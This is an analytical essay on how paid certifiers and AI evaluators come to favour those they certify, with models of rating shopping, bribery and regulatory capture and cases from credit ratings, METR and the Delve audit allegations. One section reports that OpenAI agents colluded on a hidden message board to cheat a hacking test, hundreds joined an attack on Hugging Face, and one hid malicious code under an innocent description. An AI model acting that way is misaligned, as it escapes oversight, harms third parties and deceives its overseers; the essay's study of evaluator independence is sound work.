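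Shopping also affects pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose, as before, that 30 percent of pipelines are sound. Each certifier passes every sound pipeline and 20 percent of unsound ones, and certifiers' errors are independent. The operator tries several certifiers and shows the doctor one pass.

| Certifiers tried | Chance that an unsound pipeline gets at least one pass | P(sound given the pass she sees) |
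|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |

If someone else chooses which of three certifiers' verdicts a doctor sees, the false-pass rate exceeds the 43 percent she can tolerate under the 50 percent standard, so she should ignore the pass. The rate would stay within her limit only if each certifier had an *f* of 0.17 or less. But if she could insist on seeing a pass from all three, an unsound pipeline would get all three passes less than 1 percent of the time, and a pipeline with three passes would be 98 percent likely to be sound.

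However, the certifiers' errors may not be independent. If all three use the same collection of scans, they will tend to miss the same faults. If their verdicts always agreed, the operator would gain nothing by shopping among them, but passing all three would also be no stronger evidence than passing one.

Shopping for ratings works in Skreta and Veldkamp's model because they assume investors don't allow for it. They defend this assumption by pointing out that investors had learned from a long history of simple products and would need time to notice the change. Investors who understood the selection would treat a missing rating as bad news, so sellers would publish every rating. Even if the doctor understands the problem in general, she needs to know how many certifiers this operator tried, and an ordinary attested pass doesn't include that number.

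Jeon and Lovo report some evidence of shopping from Benmelech and Dlugosz, who studied securities made from pooled debts. Agencies were more likely to downgrade those with a single rating later. But more than 80 percent had two or three ratings, so Jeon and Lovo conclude that shopping existed without being pervasive. (A seller that shows two ratings may still have hidden a third.)

Attestation doesn't prevent shopping for a favorable audit and may even encourage it. An automatic audit inside attested hardware could be cheap to repeat, and Skreta and Veldkamp note that cheaper private ratings would lead sellers to collect more of them.

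### Does competition help?

In Lizzeri's theory, competition can make certificates informative. In the earlier example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a monopolist sells everyone the same uninformative pass for 1/2. A rival then offers to certify exact quality for 0.05. A seller of quality 0.9 kept nothing after paying the monopolist but keeps 0.85 with the rival, so it switches. If the monopolist responds by making its pass free, the best sellers still prefer the rival. When they leave, the average quality of the sellers using the free pass falls, so the next-best sellers leave too, until only those below 0.1 remain. As competition drives the rival's fee towards zero, buyers learn the quality of almost everything.

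Bolton and colleagues get a result much less favourable to competition. A second good rating adds little to the first, so two competing agencies can't charge much. In the example with 80 percent trusting investors, two honest good ratings raise the value of a unit only from 95 to about 99. The fee for an inflated rating falls from 77 to 7, which reduces the temptation to sell one. But an agency that shares the market also has less future profit to lose. In the two-round version these effects cancel exactly, so an agency with a rival inflates under the same condition as a monopolist.

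Competition between two honest agencies lets a seller replace a bad rating from one with a good rating from the other, whereas with only one honest agency the seller can only suppress the bad rating. In the example, the agencies disagree about 18 products in every 100. These are as likely to be bad as good, so a unit is worth 75, but the seller publishes only the good rating and trusting investors pay 95. Bolton and colleagues prove that one honest agency is more efficient than two under their assumptions. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, so competition is worth having where it makes a dishonest certifier honest.

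Bolton and colleagues disagree with Lizzeri in large part because their models treat commitment differently. In Lizzeri's model, a rival certifier can bind itself to report exact quality, so sellers and buyers can rely on its offer. Without that commitment, it could promise exact reports, attract the market and then sell flattering ones. The agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model can't bind themselves to anything, and only the fear of losing future business restrains them.

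But commitment alone doesn't ensure that competition helps. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies always tell the truth, yet adding more of them leaves the bias in published ratings unchanged or makes it worse, because sellers have more results to choose from. This problem doesn't arise in Lizzeri's model, because certifiers measure quality exactly, so a second opinion would match the first, and because buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. Competition should therefore help where certifiers can bind themselves to a rule and receivers see every result or can correct for the missing ones.

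Competition can also distort ratings when agencies have no conflict of interest. Mariano (2008) models an agency that wants only to protect its reputation. A monopolist may be too cautious and give bad ratings to projects that look good. An agency with competitors is bolder and may give good ratings to projects that look bad on both public evidence and its own private information.

Jeon and Lovo describe, from their own work, why new certifiers have trouble proving themselves. When a rating agency rejects a project, the project doesn't go ahead, so nobody learns whether the agency was right, and only its good ratings can build a record. An agency that has to prove itself within a fixed time therefore can't credibly promise to reject bad projects, and established agencies face less pressure than an open market would suggest. A new AI auditor has the same problem if the pipelines it fails never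 go into service.

After reviewing these and other models, Jeon and Lovo find no clear answer on whether more competition between rating agencies benefits society. The measured effects, discussed below, are also mixed.

### Which assumptions fit AI pipelines?

AI pipelines have more in common with complex securities than with the goods in Lizzeri's market.

| | Lizzeri | Bolton and colleagues | AI pipelines |
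|---|---|---|---|
| Can the certifier bind itself? | Yes | No | For running a fixed test, but not for every judgement |
| How accurate is the test? | Exact | Noisy | Noisy |
| Who reads the verdict? | Buyers who draw correct conclusions | A mix of trusting and sophisticated investors | Few experts, and software that accepts whatever is on the list |
| Can the seller hide a bad result? | Buyers treat silence as bad news | Yes | Yes, unless a rule or contract prevents it |

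Attestation could bring AI certification closer to Lizzeri's assumptions, because it can bind a certifier to a published test program and pass mark. This works for tests that a machine can score, but not for judgements such as whether a poor result on one group of patients is acceptable.

The share of trusting readers is probably high. A hospital doctor has neither the time nor the data to check a diagnostic model herself. Software that checks attestations is the extreme case, because it accepts any measurement on the list regardless of how the certifier earns its fees. Large hospital groups and technology companies, the equivalent of sophisticated investors, could run their own tests. Their caution protects other receivers only if operators need their business.

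The delay before a failure comes to light may be the most serious difference from the model. In the first row of the earlier table, lying had an expected cost of 90, which outweighed a fee of 77. If failures take five years to surface and the certifier values future losses 10 percent less for each year of delay, the expected cost falls to 53 and lying becomes profitable. Bolton and colleagues also make what they call the somewhat extreme assumption that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. But a missed tumour may come to light at another hospital, after the operator has replaced the software, and nobody may connect it with the certifier. If people trace only half of such failures to the certifier, the expected cost falls to about 27.

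AI pipelines are easier to recheck than bonds. A measurement identifies exactly which software the certifier passed, so anyone with access to that software can test it again the next day, whereas nobody can repeat a bond's life to see whether its rating was reasonable. If a prompt retest had a 25 percent chance of exposing a lie, it would raise the expected cost of lying in the five-year example from 53 to about 90, and honesty would again be more profitable. The retester would need to see the certifier's own evidence as well as the software, because a different score alone doesn't show whether the certifier lied or made an honest mistake.

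## How do certifiers come to serve those they certify?

In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies earn a fee only for a good rating, which gives them an incentive to lie. A certifier that charges the same for a pass and a fail doesn't have this incentive, but an operator whose pipeline fails can still offer it extra money for a pass.

### When future fees outweigh a bribe

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models such a bribe. Buyers learn a good's true quality once they use it, and they never again trust a certifier they have caught lying. A certifier that takes a bribe *b* therefore gives up all its later profits. If it earns π per period, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's, honesty pays when

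δπ / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*

The left side is today's value of all future profits. If π is 1 and the bribe is 4, δ has to be at least 0.8 for the certifier to refuse. A certifier with a δ of 0.7 values its future profits at only 2.33, so it takes the bribe.

The fee affects both sides of this comparison. Strausz's full model uses the same market as Lizzeri's simple case, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, but an honest certifier charges a fee *p* and reports quality exactly. Sellers with quality below 2*p* don't apply, so buyers pay *p* for uncertified goods, which is their average quality. The owner of a worthless good would gain 1 − *p* from a certificate of perfect quality, and a bribe of that size is the greatest threat to honesty. The figures below assume that testing costs nothing.

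| Fee | Certifier's profit per period | Bribe it must resist | Smallest δ that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 (most profitable) | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 0.29 | 0.122 | 0.71 | 0.854 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.882 |

A monopolist would normally charge 0.25. Charging slightly more barely reduces its profit, but it leaves some better goods in the uncertified group, so lacking a certificate is less damaging and a false one is worth less. A certifier with a δ of 0.855 can be honest only if it charges more than the ordinary monopoly price. That range is very narrow here, and the first row matters more in practice. A certifier that charges very little has little to lose, so buyers have reason to doubt it.

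This is consistent with the warning that a high fee can be a sign of inflation, because that warning concerned fees paid only for passes. Strausz's fee is due whatever the verdict, so a high one gives the certifier more to lose if it is caught.

Large certifiers also have more reason to stay honest. If two certifiers split the market in the first example, each earns 0.5 per period, but a single seller can still offer a bribe of 4, so δ must be at least 0.89 for a certifier to refuse it. Strausz finds that price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which any certifier can stay honest, and that only a certifier with the whole market can stay honest at that fee. Bolton and colleagues found no such advantage for a monopolist because in their model a rival also lowers the price of a false rating.

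The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers. An outside certifier can collect future fees from every seller, but it can sell only one false certification before buyers catch it. If testing is free and three or more sellers take turns, the certifier can stay honest at values of δ too low for any seller to build a reputation alone. Collecting fees from many sellers would do less to keep a certifier of advanced AI systems honest, because it would have only a handful of clients and each could afford a very large bribe.

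Concentration also has a drawback, since Lizzeri's monopolist is honest but tells buyers very little. However, sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier for an uninformative certificate, and Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that a partly vague one also reduces the bribes a certifier must resist. Suppose half of all goods are worth 1 and half are worth nothing. Under exact certificates, the owner of a worthless good would pay up to 1 for a false one. If the certifier instead gives the top grade to only half of the good products, chosen by lottery, and a lower grade to everything else, goods with the lower grade are worth 1/3 on average, so a seller would pay at most 2/3 to move up. But making a good product then raises its expected price by only 1/3, so sellers invest less in quality.

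### Bribes that don't look like bribes

A client can also reward its certifier indirectly. Strausz's example is Arthur Andersen, which allegedly gave the energy company Enron favourable audits in exchange for other lucrative contracts. He models this by assuming that a bribe of *b* is worth λ*b* to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. If λ is one half, the bribe of 4 is worth 2, and a δ of 0.67 is enough for the certifier to refuse it. Indirect bribes are therefore easier to refuse, although probably also harder to prove.

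After the Enron scandal, American law separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this may have made auditors easier to capture, because they now have less future income to lose. His warning applies only if honest auditors would have kept the consulting work. If clients used that work to reward leniency, the separation removed a bribe.

Some certifiers cheat without extra payment, by skipping the work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. Strausz attributes the scandal mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs. Attestation could help with this kind of cheating, because it can show that a certifier ran the announced test program.

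### When the law gives the label its value

Certifiers can also stop informing people without deceiving anyone, if regulation makes the label itself worth buying. Opp, Opp and Harris study how a rating agency responds to such regulation in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. Harris, Opp and Opp (2010) give the example of capital requirements in an early summary under the same title. These requirements let a bank hold less capital against highly rated debt.

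A simplified example shows how this changes the agency's work. Suppose half of all projects are good and create a surplus of 10, while the rest are bad and lose 12. Investors won't fund a project without a high rating, since the average project loses 1. The agency can spend 1 to check whether a project is good, and it can charge the full value its label adds. The label also brings a regulatory advantage of *y*. If the agency checks every project and labels only the good ones, it earns 0.5 × (10 + *y*) − 1 per project on the market. If it labels everything without checking, it earns *y* − 1.

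| Regulatory advantage *y* | Profit if it checks | Profit if it labels everything | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 (nobody buys) | Checks |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Checks |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | Labels everything |

In the last row, the number of highly rated projects doubles and the ratings no longer carry any information. Investors know this and buy anyway. The result doesn't depend on the trusting investors who drove ratings inflation in Bolton and colleagues' model, so teaching investors to be sceptical wouldn't help.

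Opp and colleagues find that smaller regulatory advantages for high ratings can make ratings either more or less informative. For example, with a small advantage, an agency would lose more by mistakenly rejecting a good project and less by passing a bad one. An agency with an imperfect test might therefore take more or less care, depending on how common good projects are. Efing (2013) finds the largest benefits when regulators keep capital requirements tied to ratings and also discipline the agencies.

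A certificate that reduces legal liability, as some American bills have proposed for AI, could be more dangerous than a rule that ties banks' capital requirements to credit ratings. A bank saves the same capital on a good bond and a bad one if both have the same rating, but protection from lawsuits is worth most to operators who expect to lose them. Suppose a sound pipeline leads to average damages of 1 a year and an unsound one to damages of 10. A certificate that halves liability saves the operator of the sound pipeline 0.5 a year and the operator of the unsound one 5, so the worse operator would be willing to pay ten times as much for it.

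The law might protect the doctor as well. If it halved the harm she expects to suffer from a wrong report, she would rely on a pipeline that was at least 33 percent likely to be sound, instead of at least 50 percent, and the false-pass rate she tolerates would double from 0.43 to 0.86. Her patients would bear the harm she avoided, and she would have much less reason to complain about a lax certifier.

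Moving liability to the certifier may not solve the problem. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, find that holding organisations liable for their own misstatements strongly deters them from making any and raises outsiders' trust. But if organisations will buy certification at almost any price, making the certifier more liable can reduce trust. A law that protects certified operators should therefore at least leave them liable for what they tell the certifier.

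### METR and the Hugging Face inquiry

An evaluator can depend on a developer even if it takes no fee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it model access and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

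In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

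The investigators found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI supplied most of what the inquiry needed. It arranged conversations with staff and provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It also gave the investigators about $400,000 of credits for using its models (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity by Greenblatt's (2026) estimate. They could not query the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

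The investigators and OpenAI both called the inquiry independent. Greenblatt says the team followed its standard policy of taking no payment from OpenAI, and calls the company's cooperation "an excellent precedent". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis, and the resulting publication as an independent report. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

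The $400,000 in credits is probably the least worrying part of this arrangement. It is just over half a percent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced in August, raised over six months (METR's funding update). METR could have found that money elsewhere, but it could get the transcripts only from OpenAI.

OpenAI also had a large say in which questions the team could answer. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. A developer that chooses the questions is like Kamenica and Gentzkow's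 prosecutor, who designs the investigation and so doesn't need to misreport its result.

The choice of analyst visibly affected the analysis. In a footnote that a reader quoted on the forum LessWrong, the investigators describe an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The AI model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, which made its account "substantially misleading". A second AI analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. The investigators found no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose. They caught this error, but they had used AI because three people could not read all the material in a few days.

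However, the findings reflected badly on OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasts the findings with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI also invited the team back twice after the planned two days, and the investigators wrote in METR's copy of the report that the wider datasets had greatly strengthened its scientific value. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't control the answers, but it can't show what the excluded questions would have revealed.

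### Access, staff and friends

METR had worked under tighter conditions in June on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that it was bound by a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. A company can have a legitimate reason for such a review, such as keeping dangerous details secret, but security staff could check for those, and it is harder to see why a communications team needs a veto.

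Strausz's reasoning doesn't apply to an unpaid evaluator, who may lose future access by telling the truth, whereas a certifier in his model loses future income by lying. Suppose access to one developer is worth 10 to the evaluator, and a harsh report carries a 30 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss from a harsh report is then 3. If softening the report carries a 10 percent chance of a scandal that would lose the evaluator 20 in trust and funding, the expected loss from softening is only 2. The evaluator then has a reason to soften the report even if nobody makes a threat.

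An evaluator that works with several developers is under less pressure. If its access is worth 10 in total but comes equally from four companies, the same harsh report lowers that value by 0.75, and honesty is the better choice. METR has moved in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

Developers still decide how much access to give evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and defined independence as holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. A team that can work only while the developer keeps its accounts open does not clearly meet the operational part of this definition. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any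 authority METR has over it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the company's November agreements with METR and three other assessors fall short of that promise.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. Bak-Coleman (2026) points to staff movement and overlapping boards in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. For example, the chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

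Bak-Coleman also notes that many of these groups grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds work on the risk of AI catastrophe. Depending on this money may bias them in the opposite direction. Funders who worry about catastrophe have no obvious wish for reassuring reports, so an evaluator that wants to please them might exaggerate danger.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of nine auditing regimes, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient in the hope of being chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work, because that body decides whether to reappoint them.

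In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), two of 15 professionals who work with AI in Ireland and the UK reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. Both worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity at large companies. Ten of the 15 said they had to have blind faith in third parties' compliance. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and didn't set out to interview auditors, so the interviews can't show how common the pressure is. The blind faith may matter more than the pressure, since certifiers have less to fear from customers who don't question compliance.

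### Telling dependence from bias

Dependence gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, but the evaluator is biased only if its reports are more lenient than its evidence supports. The facts about METR establish dependence but not bias, and showing bias would require a different kind of evidence for each tie.

| Tie | Example | What would show bias |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI's agreement limited the questions | Access shrinks after harsh reports, and later reports become milder |
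| Free computing | OpenAI's $400,000 of credits | Analysts using other companies' models judge the same transcripts more harshly |
| Review before publication | OpenAI approved METR's June post | Drafts lose unfavourable conclusions without any new evidence |
| Repeat work | METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports | Regular evaluators are more lenient than newcomers given the same evidence |
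| Staff and social ties | METR shares a research centre with lab staff | Evaluators with ties are more lenient than colleagues without them |

Most of these tests need two evaluators to judge the same material, which random second audits could provide. METR's public list already separates evaluations done in partnership with developers from those done without them, but a difference in verdicts between the two groups could reflect a difference in the models. The partnered evaluations include OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the others include DeepSeek's.

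The AI analyst would be the easiest to test. Human experts could select transcripts in which an agent clearly acted maliciously. If OpenAI's model identifies the malice in 60 percent of them and a rival's model in 80 percent, a trial with about 80 transcripts for each model would detect the difference four times in five. The trial should also include agents built by other companies. If OpenAI's model misses malice in those agents just as often, it is lenient in general, and the investigators would need a better analyst but would have no sign of favouritism.

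Retaliation against a critical evaluator can be seen only over time. OpenAI signed its November agreement with METR less than three months after the unfavourable report on Hugging Face, so that report didn't end the relationship. But a single case can't show whether METR would have received broader access if the report had been more favourable.

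## How have paid certifiers behaved in practice?

Credit rating agencies, garages that test car emissions and firms that inspect factories have produced thousands of the paired judgements that would distinguish bias from dependence or honest error, but AI evaluators have so far produced few.

### Two departments of one rating agency

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices, called tranches, that are repaid in a fixed order. The tranche repaid first is the safest and usually gets the top rating, AAA. Investors accept less interest on AAA debt, so a seller gains if the rating agency allows a larger AAA tranche.

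In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings a leading agency gave 916 CDOs with those its own model implied. In a working version of the study, which covers CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they found that the actual AAA tranches were on average 12.1 percent larger than the model implied.

The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, and the model's own output would have been more accurate than the published ratings. This suggests that analysts were not just correcting the model's mistakes, since honest corrections should have made the ratings more accurate. The largest adjustments did go to the CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, which is what honest analysts would do if the model sometimes made those tranches too small by mistake. Sincere over-optimism could still explain why the adjusted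 ratings were less accurate.

Another comparison makes sincere over-optimism less likely. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of the same agency, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The two had different financial incentives, and the department rating new CDOs made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the underlying loans, long gaps between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 do not explain the difference. If the rating department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's key test. The agency therefore had the knowledge to be stricter. Investors seem not to have noticed, since the interest rates on new CDOs didn't reflect the difference in assumptions.

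### What changed when issuers began to pay

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's began charging issuers, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) note in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. During those four years, the two agencies often rated the same bond while Moody's charged the issuer and S&P charged investors.

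Jiang and colleagues use Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. An improving economy can't easily explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P became more generous only with bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts such favouritism toward valuable clients.

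*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers a more favourable explanation for the higher ratings, which is that the agencies were better informed. A company that has a contract with an agency may share information that it keeps from the public. Bonsall compared the agencies before and after each switch to issuer-pay and found that those paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those paid by investors.

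Both explanations can be partly right. Suppose half of all bonds have a 2 percent chance of default and half have an 8 percent chance. An agency without inside information might rate them all at 5 percent. With inside information and a wish to please, it might rate the safe ones at 1 percent and the risky ones at 6 percent. It then understates the risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but investors can tell the bonds apart. An investor who knows about the bias is better off than before, but one who believes the ratings will overpay for both kinds.

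Inside information alone does not easily explain why S&P gave more generous ratings to companies that paid higher fees. Weaker companies might have the most private information to share, but it is less clear why companies paying high fees would have more good news. Still, Bonsall's result is a strong reason not to simply cut ties between certifiers and the companies they certify. METR could get the transcripts for its Hugging Face inquiry only from OpenAI, and a more distant investigator might not have obtained them.

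### A third agency and a lenient rival

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch, a competitor to Moody's and S&P, grew by different amounts. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. The loss of predictive power points to a decline in rating quality, whereas higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer.

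This result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that would have received higher ratings anyway.

The evidence on CDOs shows more directly how a rival can affect an agency. If sellers were shopping for the most lenient honest agency, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, tranches with a single rating should do worst, because their sellers may have hidden a lower one. The downgrades in Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis* fit this pattern, especially where S&P gave the single rating.

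*Rating Shopping or Catering?* concludes instead that agencies catered to issuers, relaxing their own standards to match a rival's. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, which pure shopping doesn't explain. The two agencies often disagreed about the risks but approved AAA tranches of the same size, and each raised its ratings above its model's output when the other had more lenient assumptions. The studies cover different securities, and some count downgrades while others count defaults, so both practices may have occurred.

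Catering is worse for the doctor than shopping because asking for more certificates doesn't protect her. If the second and third certifiers match the first, their passes give her no new information.

### Cars and factories

Drivers have little reason to want a strict emissions test, because other people breathe most of the pollution from their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

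Honest error wouldn't obviously explain why pass rates rise with the number of rival garages, since every garage is supposed to apply the same standard. Garages lose customers by failing them, which suggests a motive for leniency. New York also limits what garages can charge, and those that can't attract drivers with a lower price may do so by being lenient. The garages weren't randomly assigned their competitors, so unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern.

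Clothing brands and other large buyers use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when a member of the audit team had inspected that factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations.

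The effect of training suggests that auditors make honest errors, since an untrained inspector may overlook a blocked fire exit that a trained one would report, but the effect of payment suggests that incentives matter too. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem. The figures could also have innocent explanations, because well-run factories may be more willing to pay for audits, and a returning auditor may find that the factory has fixed earlier problems. An experiment in Gujarat avoided this difficulty by assigning auditors at random.

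### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 reports, which many software companies need to win large customers, describe how a company protects data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. The company describes its systems and security measures, and an independent accounting firm designs and runs the tests and writes the conclusions. In a Type II report, the firm also checks whether the measures worked over several months.

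Delve sold software that was supposed to make this process much faster. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after leaving MIT, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve also arranged the auditors, so clients bought help with the audit and access to the auditor from the same company.

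In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet open to the public. The spreadsheet linked to confidential draft reports, which the email called fraudulent. Someone at one of the client companies then examined the reports with other clients. The resulting account, published in *Delve* in March 2026 under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and inventing evidence.

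DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and 81 forms for another security standard. The same ungrammatical sentence about policies appeared in 492 of the reports, and the same sentence about security software appeared in 493. The remaining company had written its own detailed description, but its report had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, because compliance companies often help their clients draft descriptions. The auditors' conclusions matter more. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had not suffered a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff or their roles during the audit period, so the measures that those events would trigger could not be tested. If each client had even a 10 percent chance of making such a staff change, independently of the others, the chance that none of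 the 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

DeepDelver found drafts that contained the auditor's tests and verdict before the client had supplied its description or signature, which is the most damaging part of the allegation. In two entries, someone had filled the spreadsheet with meaningless letters, and the same letters appeared in the resulting reports. This is good evidence that software generated the drafts. It doesn't prove that nobody checked the evidence before signing the final versions, so DeepDelver also compared drafts with published reports. In one case, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature.

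DeepDelver alleges that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. The post describes them as parts of one operation that was based in India, had little or no real presence in the United States, and signed whatever Delve prepared. A Gradient director reportedly offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and the other certificate for less than $2,000. A draft in a third firm's name still contained Accorp's licence number.

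DeepDelver is not a neutral witness, because the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to customers' security questions. That admission is also useful evidence of how the certificates worked. Some large customers ticked a box without opening the report, while others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack) that the company had never carried out. The company lost several sales as a result.

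### What Delve admitted and denied

In an email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik admitted that human error had made public a document containing links to draft audit reports. But he said that no outsider had entered Delve's platform and that clients' reports remained valid, and he called the fraud claims false.

After the post appeared, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to the business magazine Inc. In a 3 April video quoted by The Tech, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

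Templates could explain why the companies' descriptions look alike. They are a poor explanation for an auditor's verdict written before the client had described what was being audited, unless the auditor did the tests later and happened to confirm every word. The auditors' working papers could settle this, because they should show who looked at what and when.

A further leak, allegedly from a Delve employee, included a recording in which Kaushik reportedly questions whether an audit partner had reviewed any evidence and accepts that it might not have. This account deserves some caution because it comes from *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a blog post by Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor that advertises Drata, another such vendor.

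### What investors, courts and accountants did

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners, the investment firm that had led a $32 million funding round in Delve, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one. Several clients announced they were leaving. According to bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*, the software company Lovable, which Delve had used in its marketing, said it had already switched to a competitor in late 2025. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve said it would stay in business and offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

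The affair also reached the courts after a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models. Hackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used software tool with security certificates obtained through Delve, and took data on more than 40,000 contractors. Captain Compliance reports that contractors filed five lawsuits in the first week of April, one of which names Delve as a defendant. At least one other, which Compliance Hub describes, names only Mercor.

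The plaintiffs suing Delve have a difficult case to make, because the certificate could have been worthless without having caused the breach. The attackers used stolen login details to publish infected versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. Login details can be stolen even from a company that has passed an honest audit. The plaintiffs would need evidence that a real audit would have found the weakness, or that Mercor would have avoided LiteLLM without the certificate.

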